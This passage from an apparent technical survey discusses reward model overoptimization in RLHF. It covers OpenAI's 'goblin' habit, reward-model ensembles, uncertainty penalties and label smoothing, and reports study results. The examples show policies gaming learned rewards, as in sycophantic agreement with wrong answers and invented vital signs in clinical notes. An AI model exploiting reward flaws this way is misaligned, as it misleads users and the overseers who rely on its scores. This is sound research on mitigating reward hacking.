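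The published evidence is inconclusive because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no training run without the new signal. It also did not disclose how it turned the ratings into a reward, so outsiders can't check for overfitting or for other properties that correlate with thumbs-up ratings.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed until the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

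The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as all other output.

The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

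This comparison holds the task fixed but not the rest of the response. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the output would separate the two explanations. A policy would learn the habit in either case, because its outputs that mentioned goblins tended to score higher. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the difference in score was.

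OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they tripled from 6% to 18% of responses with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

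OpenAI then describes a loop through which the habit could grow from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the policy's output.
4. Developers use some of that output as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next model learns the word by imitation and produces it even more readily.

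Once the habit is in the fine-tuning examples, it no longer depends on the reward. The later models fit this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit.

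The likely cause is that creature words correlated with the playful style the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI did not disclose whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs or from a language model following written instructions. A trained reward model could have overfit to a few whimsical examples, while a language model following instructions may have treated goblins as a sign of playfulness. OpenAI also did not report testing whether people who chose the Nerdy personality liked the creatures.

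OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when that model is used in Codex. The company did not report a training run that changed only the reward or only the fine-tuning data, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the spread.

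## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined so that one model's error counts for less. Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds usually agree on responses similar to the training data, because the data largely determine those scores. Scores for unfamiliar responses depend more on random differences in training, so models that overfit in different ways should disagree where one of them is wrong.

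The models in an ensemble can make the same errors. In the bandit example with one wrong label, a table of scores trained on the 1,001 comparisons ranks arm 3 first whatever its random seed, so five tables would make the same mistake. If each table instead trains on 1,001 comparisons drawn at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, each has a 37% chance of training without the mislabeled comparison, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five does. The seed matters more in a neural network because it can affect which features the network uses to fit a label.

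### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same question. Answer A is sound. Answer B is poor but contains an odd phrase that the first model rewards because of a mislabelled training pair.

| | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Answer B | 4.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

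The mean favours B, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The minimum favours A, because a response does well only if every model scores it highly. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores to penalize disagreement. It favours A at the λ of 0.5 used here, but would favour B if λ were below about 0.10. The minimum and the variance penalty can also underrate a good but unusual answer if one model gives it too low a score.

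The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same ranking requires halving λ. Since longer training tends to widen margins, a λ that suits models trained for one epoch may be too large for models trained for three.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix. If the fifth model scored both answers 3 points lower, the minimum would always be that model's score and the other four would have no influence. The shift would also distort the variance, but it would not change the ranking by the mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the zero point by adding a small loss penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

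### Five models that differ only in their seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules in a simulation that used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each ensemble had five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in most experiments. The models in an ensemble differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They trained for five epochs on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version the labels matched the gold model's scores, and in the other the researchers reversed 25% of the labels.

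With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The 75% figure overstates the practical difference, because a percentage change in a reward score depends on where zero is set. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, responses chosen by ensembles beat those chosen by single models about 58% of the time. The advantage was larger with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, where responses chosen by the ensemble's mean score won 72% of comparisons and those chosen with a variance penalty won 74%.

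Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement. The ensembles' results remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

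They also measured how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses that the models disagreed about, as the theory of ensembles predicts. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), PPO on the mean was no better than PPO on a single model, winning 50.8% of comparisons. PPO on the minimum won 57.9%, and PPO with the variance penalty won 59.0%.

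Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model usually added little. Choosing the single model with the lowest validation loss would not have been a good substitute for an ensemble. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

These results come from reward models trained for five epochs, and an ensemble may help less when the models are trained for only one. The simulation's label errors are all random, so no reward model could learn a bias that labellers share.

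### Different pretraining and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, helpful dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each version, which also changed the texts it saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

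The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining only 40% of the time.

The table compares ensembles of five reward models with shared pretraining to ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. It shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. With a single reward model, the best summary won 85.3% of the time.

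| Rule | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than changing the rule for combining rewards, and the plain mean did as well as any cautious alternative. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons and also preferred the ensembles to single models. In its ratings, the advantage of varying the pretraining seed was significant on summaries but not on dialogue.

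Ensembles reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the T5 judge's average score for summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy trained on a single reward model. When it trained on the mean of five separately pretrained models, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82. The T5 judge's scores showed no such fall with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, but PaLM 2's evaluations showed that some of those policies got worse as they moved further from the starting policy.

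Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that survived in policies trained on the mean of separately pretrained models:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Both traits were only slightly more common in the chosen summaries.
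- In the third task, where the reward was for agreeing with a source article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Policies trained on single members of the ensemble developed the same habits, although only three of the five did so for lists. An error shared by a majority of members is thus enough to skew the ensemble's mean. The researchers suggest that disagreement between members is a reliable sign of error near the responses they trained on but not far away, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

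The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles mainly against random label errors and random variation between training runs, and the ensembles handled both well. Human comparisons also contain spurious correlations, which every model trained on those comparisons can learn.

### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

A short calculation shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose each of k models makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

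[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.8 and five models, the averaged error has variance 0.84σ², so averaging removes only 16% of the error variance. Even an unlimited number of models would remove only 20%. If the errors were independent, five models would remove 80%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply this to best-of-n sampling in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the errors of the mean score have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v log n) on average, not counting any error shared by all responses to the prompt. At ρ = 0.8, replacing one model with five would let a developer raise n from 100 to about 240 without raising the bound, or to 10 billion if the models' errors were independent.

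Correlation between models also limits an ensemble's accuracy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse models that choose between two answers. By their formula, five independent models that are each right 84% of the time are 98.7% accurate together. With a correlation of 0.8, the five reach only 86%, and adding more models cannot raise that above 87%.

The variance penalty can't make up for this. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected variance of the scores within an ensemble is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, assuming the models share a zero point. In the example with ρ = 0.8, that is 0.16σ², which is the part that averaging removes. Most of the remaining 0.84σ² is error common to all five models, which causes no disagreement between them.

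No rule that uses only the scores can detect an error that all the models share. If all five models give long answers an extra 0.5, their scores look the same whether long answers are that much better or the models are wrong. A developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

### Recent tests of combination rules

Afrin and Shihab also measured correlated errors in existing evaluators. In one audit, four evaluators reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four evaluators share. For example, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.56 if the variance of the judge's noise were 36% of the variance of an evaluator's error.

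A second experiment used a true measure of quality, whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and about 3% were correct. The researchers tested every combination of five reward models and compared six rules for choosing an answer. With all five models, the plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a rule that weighted models by their error covariance each picked a correct answer for 13, and the best single model did so for 9. Chance could explain each of these differences from the mean.

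Using an ensemble at all had a small but detectable benefit. An ensemble of five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its chosen answers less. These results cover one task and one weak generator, so they don't establish that the rules are equivalent under strong optimization. Coste and colleagues found evidence for the cautious rules when choosing among thousands of responses and when training for thousands of PPO steps.

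Wang and colleagues instead fit a separate weight for each model, using a small number of prompts with known true rewards. A weight can be negative, so if a model tends to give wrong answers high scores, its high scores can count against an answer. They report that this made selection more robust to reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics. The known answers provide evidence from outside the ensemble, but they are seldom available for the open-ended tasks where developers most need learned reward models.

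Even a reliable second measure of quality is hard to find for such tasks. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a test that uses two independent measures of quality to put an upper limit on the error of the mean. With 80 mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

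### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times as much memory and computation as one. A more efficient design uses one shared network, called the trunk, with several output layers, called heads. The trunk processes each response once, and each head turns the result into its own score.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model that had three heads on one trunk with an ensemble of three separate reward models. In both cases, the reward was the minimum of the three scores. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. In long PPO runs, the two designs reached similar gold scores and did better than a single reward model. The three-headed model trained for one epoch, while the separate models each trained for three.

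That result is surprising, because the heads use the same features and so should share most of their errors. The different training lengths also make it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from disagreement between the heads. The design works only if the heads' scores are combined with a rule such as the minimum or a variance penalty, because each head computes a weighted sum of the trunk's features, and the mean of several heads is another weighted sum that a single head could have computed.

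Earlier evidence for ensembles with a shared trunk was weak. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that such an ensemble gave better-calibrated probabilities on summaries, but that its uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that their own results differed because their data had more open-ended questions. They also suggest that three heads may be close to the best number, because more could add noise instead of useful variety.

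Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let the models differ more than multiple heads do, because each member has its own added weights throughout the network. If each adapter adds 2% to the number of weights, five need only 10% more storage. They save less computation than multiple heads, though, because each adapter changes the network's internal state, so every response has to go through the network once per adapter. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), a direct comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

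### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merge several reward models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work, but networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough for averaging to work. In their tests, the merged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average. To make the members differ, they varied the data order, learning rate and dropout, and started some runs from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuned model.

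To test whether weight averaging reduces memorization, researchers reversed 25% of the training labels. A single model matched roughly a third to a half of the reversed labels, depending on the run. Its accuracy on new pairs of the same kind was about 77%, so a model that had memorized nothing would have matched only about 23%. Averaging the weights of two models lowered the match rate by a few points compared with averaging their scores, and gave better accuracy on summaries from other policies. Weight averaging therefore removed some of the memorization, but much of it remained.

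Ramé and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer picks out features and the second gives each a weight. Suppose each training run learns a certain feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights scales the feature down by p in both layers, so its influence is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then has about 20 times the influence of one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times when averaging scores. Features that help a network memorize a wrong label tend to differ between runs, so weight averaging reduces their influence the most.

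Averaging the weights of two reward models also produced a better policy than averaging their scores. A policy trained on a merger of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so it would have rated a policy higher for matching its biases. Merging ten models delayed the eventual decline in quality but did not raise the peak, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

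Weight averaging does not protect against an error that every run learns. A feature with p = 1 keeps its full influence while rarer features lose theirs, and Ramé and colleagues expect that a merged model would keep a preference for long summaries if all its members had one. Merging also leaves only one score, so a developer can't measure disagreement between the members. And because the members must share their pretraining, a developer can't merge the separately pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

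## Estimating uncertainty with a single reward model

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing several models. A single reward model can instead estimate it by measuring how much of the training data is relevant to the response it is scoring. This captures epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data would remove.

### Subtracting a confidence width

Pessimistic maximum likelihood fits the scores in the usual way and then lowers each one by a confidence width. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for a bandit, where every arm has its own score:

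r_pess(a) = r_fit(a) − √([(L + εI)⁻¹]_aa / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons. The matrix L has a diagonal entry for each arm a, equal to the share of comparisons that include a, and its entry for two different arms is minus the share that compare those two. The small constant ε makes the matrix invertible. The width is larger for arms with fewer comparisons.

With enough data, a policy that picks the arm with the highest pessimistic score has almost no regret, provided that the best arm keeps at least a fixed share of the comparisons and all scores stay within fixed bounds. The other arms don't need this coverage, because the larger confidence width of a rarely compared arm offsets any undeserved high score.

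When Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms with unbounded scores, the method overfit and overoptimized, as ordinary maximum likelihood did. They suggest that the lack of bounds may be the cause, though they ran only one random seed.

The earlier example with one wrong label supports this explanation. After training, the worthless arm 3 scored four points above arm 1, but for any ε the formula lowers arm 3 by at most 0.15 more than arm 1. Multiplying the widths by 30 would close the four-point gap, but further training widens the gap without limit while the widths stay the same.

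### A width from the last layer

Zhu and colleagues also note that an exact confidence interval is hard to compute for a neural network. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which approximates one using only the network's last layer.

Let e be the list of features that reach the reward model's last layer, so that the score is the weighted sum φ·e. If the features are held fixed, this last step is a linear regression with weights φ. The method adds up the features of every chosen and rejected response in the training data:

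M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The width of a new response's score is then

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the confidence level. Suppose one feature marks detailed answers and appears in 1,000 training responses, while another marks an odd phrase and appears in four. If the two never occur together and λ = 1, the widths are 0.03b for detail and 0.45b for the phrase. The calculation is cheap because M has to be inverted only once.

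The theorem behind this width assumes an infinitely wide network. Another limitation is that M measures how often a feature appears rather than how often a comparison tests it. If both responses in every pair have some feature, its weight cancels out of every margin, so the labels give no information about it, yet its width is small. The matrix L in the bandit formula avoids this problem because it is built from comparisons.

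AdvPO then trains the policy against the worst weights in the confidence region. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The lowest advantage over the references that any weights in the region allow is

φ·g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

and the policy maximizes this minus the usual KL penalty. This is less cautious than penalizing each response separately. Suppose a rarely seen feature has the value +1 in half of the policy's responses and −1 in the other half, and averages zero in the references. A separate penalty would lower every score. But an error in that feature's weight can't change the average score, so AdvPO applies no penalty for it.

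Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter models trained on human comparisons and judged the results with a mix of GPT-4 and human ratings. The table shows how often AdvPO's responses won and lost, with ties left out.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| PPO with a separate penalty for each response | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
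| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

Much of AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO on summaries seems to come from the references, since giving them to PPO as well cut the lead from 57 points to 16.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model estimates how much its score could vary given the uncertainty in its weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution of the weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The curvature of the loss sets the spread, which is wider where the loss is flatter because more weight values fit the data about equally well.

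They applied this to the added weights of a LoRA reward model. A response's score then has variance Λ = gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g measures how strongly each weight affects the score. The developer subtracts a multiple of Λ or of its square root from the score. If only the last layer were uncertain, g would be the feature list e, and the formula would have the same form as AdvPO's.

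The two methods treat memorized pairs differently. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only 0.02 for a pair memorized with p = 0.98. Memorizing an unusual pair therefore does little to reduce the estimated uncertainty about its features, whereas AdvPO's matrix M gives the pair full weight.

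Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses. The gold score of responses chosen by the ordinary proxy eventually fell, and the Laplace uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this overoptimization. An ensemble clearly beat the ordinary proxy, and adding the penalty to the ensemble improved it further. They report these results as curves for one very small proxy, so the size of the benefit for larger reward models is unknown.

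### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can replace an uncertain score with a stronger model's judgment instead of lowering it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human preference pairs and sent its most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

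Their reward model takes two responses together as input and predicts the margin between them. They argue that the uncertainty of a single score is poorly defined, because preference data do not fix the scores' zero point. The model's uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the training data, which is weighted by p(1 − p) as in the Laplace method. The judge decides any pair whose uncertainty is above a chosen threshold.

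The table shows accuracy when the judge decided 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small errors in content despite differences in style.

| Who decides | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Judge decides randomly chosen pairs | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| Judge decides the most uncertain pairs | 91.6% | 81.9% |
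| Judge decides every pair | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty therefore helps to find the reward model's mistakes on benchmark pairs, but the benefit for policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no referral, 28.5% when the judge decided a random 17.5% of pairs, and 29.8% when it decided the most uncertain 18.3%. Choosing by uncertainty beat random choice at all three thresholds that Xu and colleagues tried. But randomly referring 6.4% of pairs gave a win rate of 26.5%, lower than with no referral, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

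A language-model judge could in principle flag its own uncertainty and request help, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that language models are unreliable at this.

### Checking whether an advantage could change sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of a response's advantage, and therefore whether training makes that response more or less likely. In their experiments, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average score.

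Let h be the response's last-layer features and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the last layer's weights by a vector δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − h̄), which is at most the length of δ times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.3, but their features are 2 and 10 away from the group average, which gives Δ values of 0.15 and 0.03. With ε = 0.05, the first response keeps two thirds of its advantage. The second response's advantage is multiplied by −0.67, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely.

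Unlike AdvPO, this method doesn't need the reward model's training data, so it also works with a downloaded reward model. But Δ measures only how fragile a decision is, not how much data supports it, because it treats every change in the weights as equally plausible, even changes that the training data would rule out.

The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response, in five of the six settings tested.

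| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

AdvPO was much less consistent here than in its original tests. It helped a great deal with the smallest model, but on summaries with Qwen 1.5B it did worse than standard training. On general instructions, it only kept the policy near its starting level. SignCert-PO never did clearly worse than standard training, and its gains were largest when the reward model was trained on little preference data. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), however, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and standard training.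 Ono and colleagues also tuned every method using the gold model, which a developer training on human preferences would not have.

### Treating close scores as ties

Reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, and a policy can learn from those differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A Skywork reward model scored two correct answers, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, at −1.3 and −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

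One method puts responses with similar scores into groups and replaces each score with the rank of its group. It estimates the noise in a score by running the reward model four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the model's units. Two responses can share a group if their true scores probably differ by less than a tolerance, such as 10 points for the Skywork model.

The tolerance matters more than the uncertainty estimate. Suppose two scores differ by 5 points, the tolerance is 10 and the required probability is 0.8. If the standard deviation of the difference is 3, the probability of a tie is 0.95, and the responses can share a group. If it is 8, the probability drops to 0.70, and they can't. More uncertainty makes a tie less likely here, whereas a cautious method would make it more likely. The method is better understood as a way to ignore small differences. It can remove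 a small bonus for a spurious feature, even if the reward model is certain about it, but not a large one. With a tolerance of 10, it would still rank Djokovic above Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by adding a spurious preference for hedging to the training data. In 10% or 20% of the training pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly". At 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at its task and then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance.

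With four public reward models, grouping gave better policies in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. The threshold for "better" was only one standard deviation over three runs. Some of the gains were only smaller declines from the starting policy. With one reward model, for example, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 47.2% to 39.5% after training on raw scores and to 45.9% after training on grouped ones.

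### Errors the reward model is certain about

An uncertainty penalty works only if errors occur mainly where uncertainty is high. Singha (2026) states this as a formal assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, but tests the method in grid worlds and simulated robots, not on reward models trained from preferences.

The assumption fails for a spurious feature that appears throughout the dataset. In the earlier cooking data, the longer response wins 80% of the time. If there are 10,000 pairs and the model can use only length, the best-fitting bonus for the longer response is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its standard error is 1/√(10,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.025, so subtracting two standard errors lowers the bonus by only 0.05. An odd phrase that appears in one mislabelled pair has a standard error of at least 2, so the same subtraction lowers its score by at least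 4.

The standard error measures uncertainty about how well length predicts the labels, not about whether people want length for its own sake. The penalty may also stay small relative to the bonus when a policy writes far longer answers than any in the data. If the bonus is proportional to the extra length, its standard error is too, so the penalty remains under 4% of the bonus.

### Does uncertainty predict errors on a policy's own output?

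The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who saved responses every ten steps of a PPO run and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both dialogue and summaries, the last-layer width grew with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The disagreement between three smaller reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially on summaries. So the width can be used to detect that a run is going wrong. But the width and the gap both tend to grow as a policy drifts, so this trend doesn't establish that the width can be used to identify the overrated responses within one batch.

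Ono and colleagues found that, for individual responses from the starting policy, the proxy's advantage had the same sign as the gold model's more often when Δ was larger. For later stages of training, they confirmed only that Δ still predicted whether a sign would stay the same under changes to the whole reward model, which doesn't establish that the sign was correct.

Existing methods have had mixed results on fixed datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that they usually picked more reliable predictions than random selection did, but not consistently across three preference datasets. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), two earlier methods gave about the same uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar subjects as on ordinary chat. Both papers propose methods that compete with the ones they tested. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several approaches and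 found that the best one varied from case to case.

The tests on policy output probably overstate how well these methods work, because simulations with a gold model leave out the mistakes that human labellers share. A reward model's estimated uncertainty would be lowest on those mistakes.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Outside evidence can expose confident errors, depending largely on which outputs the developer checks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes envelope sampling, which favours outputs that could become common if the judge's scores were somewhat wrong, regardless of how certain the judge is. Suppose a policy trained on the judge writes a certain answer 1% of the time. If that answer's score may be 1 too low and β is 0.25, training on the correct score could raise its share to 36%.

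In one experiment, a language model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with true ones on a sample of answers. After they labeled 256 of the model's typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because those answers were nearly always correct and so rarely exposed the judge's mistake. When they used envelope sampling to choose the 256 answers, the error rate was 2.1%.

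A second experiment used a judge that scored clinical notes for completeness and so rewarded invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the policy against the revised judge. Before training, 1.6% of the policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the figure was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes were typical ones and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Both experiments used a prompted language model as the judge, so they don't show how well a reward model trained on preference pairs would respond to the same correction.

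## Regularization and changes to the training data

Ensembles and uncertainty estimates try to limit the harm from a reward model's errors without correcting them. A developer can also change the training so that the model makes fewer errors. These changes can target memorized label noise, damage to pretrained features from preference training, or reliance on spurious features. A method that reduces one of these problems may have no effect on another.

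### Letting the labels soften

Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose for the bandit's problem, changes the labels during training. Every label starts at 1, meaning that the chosen response is certainly better. After each epoch, it moves part of the way to the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · σ(r_c − r_r).

The reward model trains on the new labels in the next epoch. For a label y and a margin m, the loss is −y · log σ(m) − (1 − y) · log σ(−m), which is lowest when the predicted probability σ(m) equals y instead of 1.

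The bandit with one wrong label shows how this method treats common and rare pairs. With a learning rate of 0.01, as before, arm 1's reward is about 1.0 higher than arm 2's after the first epoch, so the model gives arm 1 a 73% chance of winning. Each label here is the probability that arm 1 wins. With γ = 0.7, the value Zhu and colleagues used for language models, the label falls from 1 to 0.81 in the 731 comparisons that arm 1 won and rises from 0 to 0.51 in the 269 that it lost. The average label is still 0.73, so the second epoch pulls the margin towards the same value as the first.

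In the single mistaken comparison, arm 3 beats arm 1. One update hardly changes arm 3's score, and after the first epoch the model gives arm 3 only a 38% chance of winning. The label falls from 1 to 0.57, then to 0.44 and 0.40 after the next two epochs. By then it nearly matches the prediction, so the pair has almost no further effect. Arm 3's score stays near zero and below arm 1's, whereas ordinary training would rank arm 3 first after about 60 epochs.

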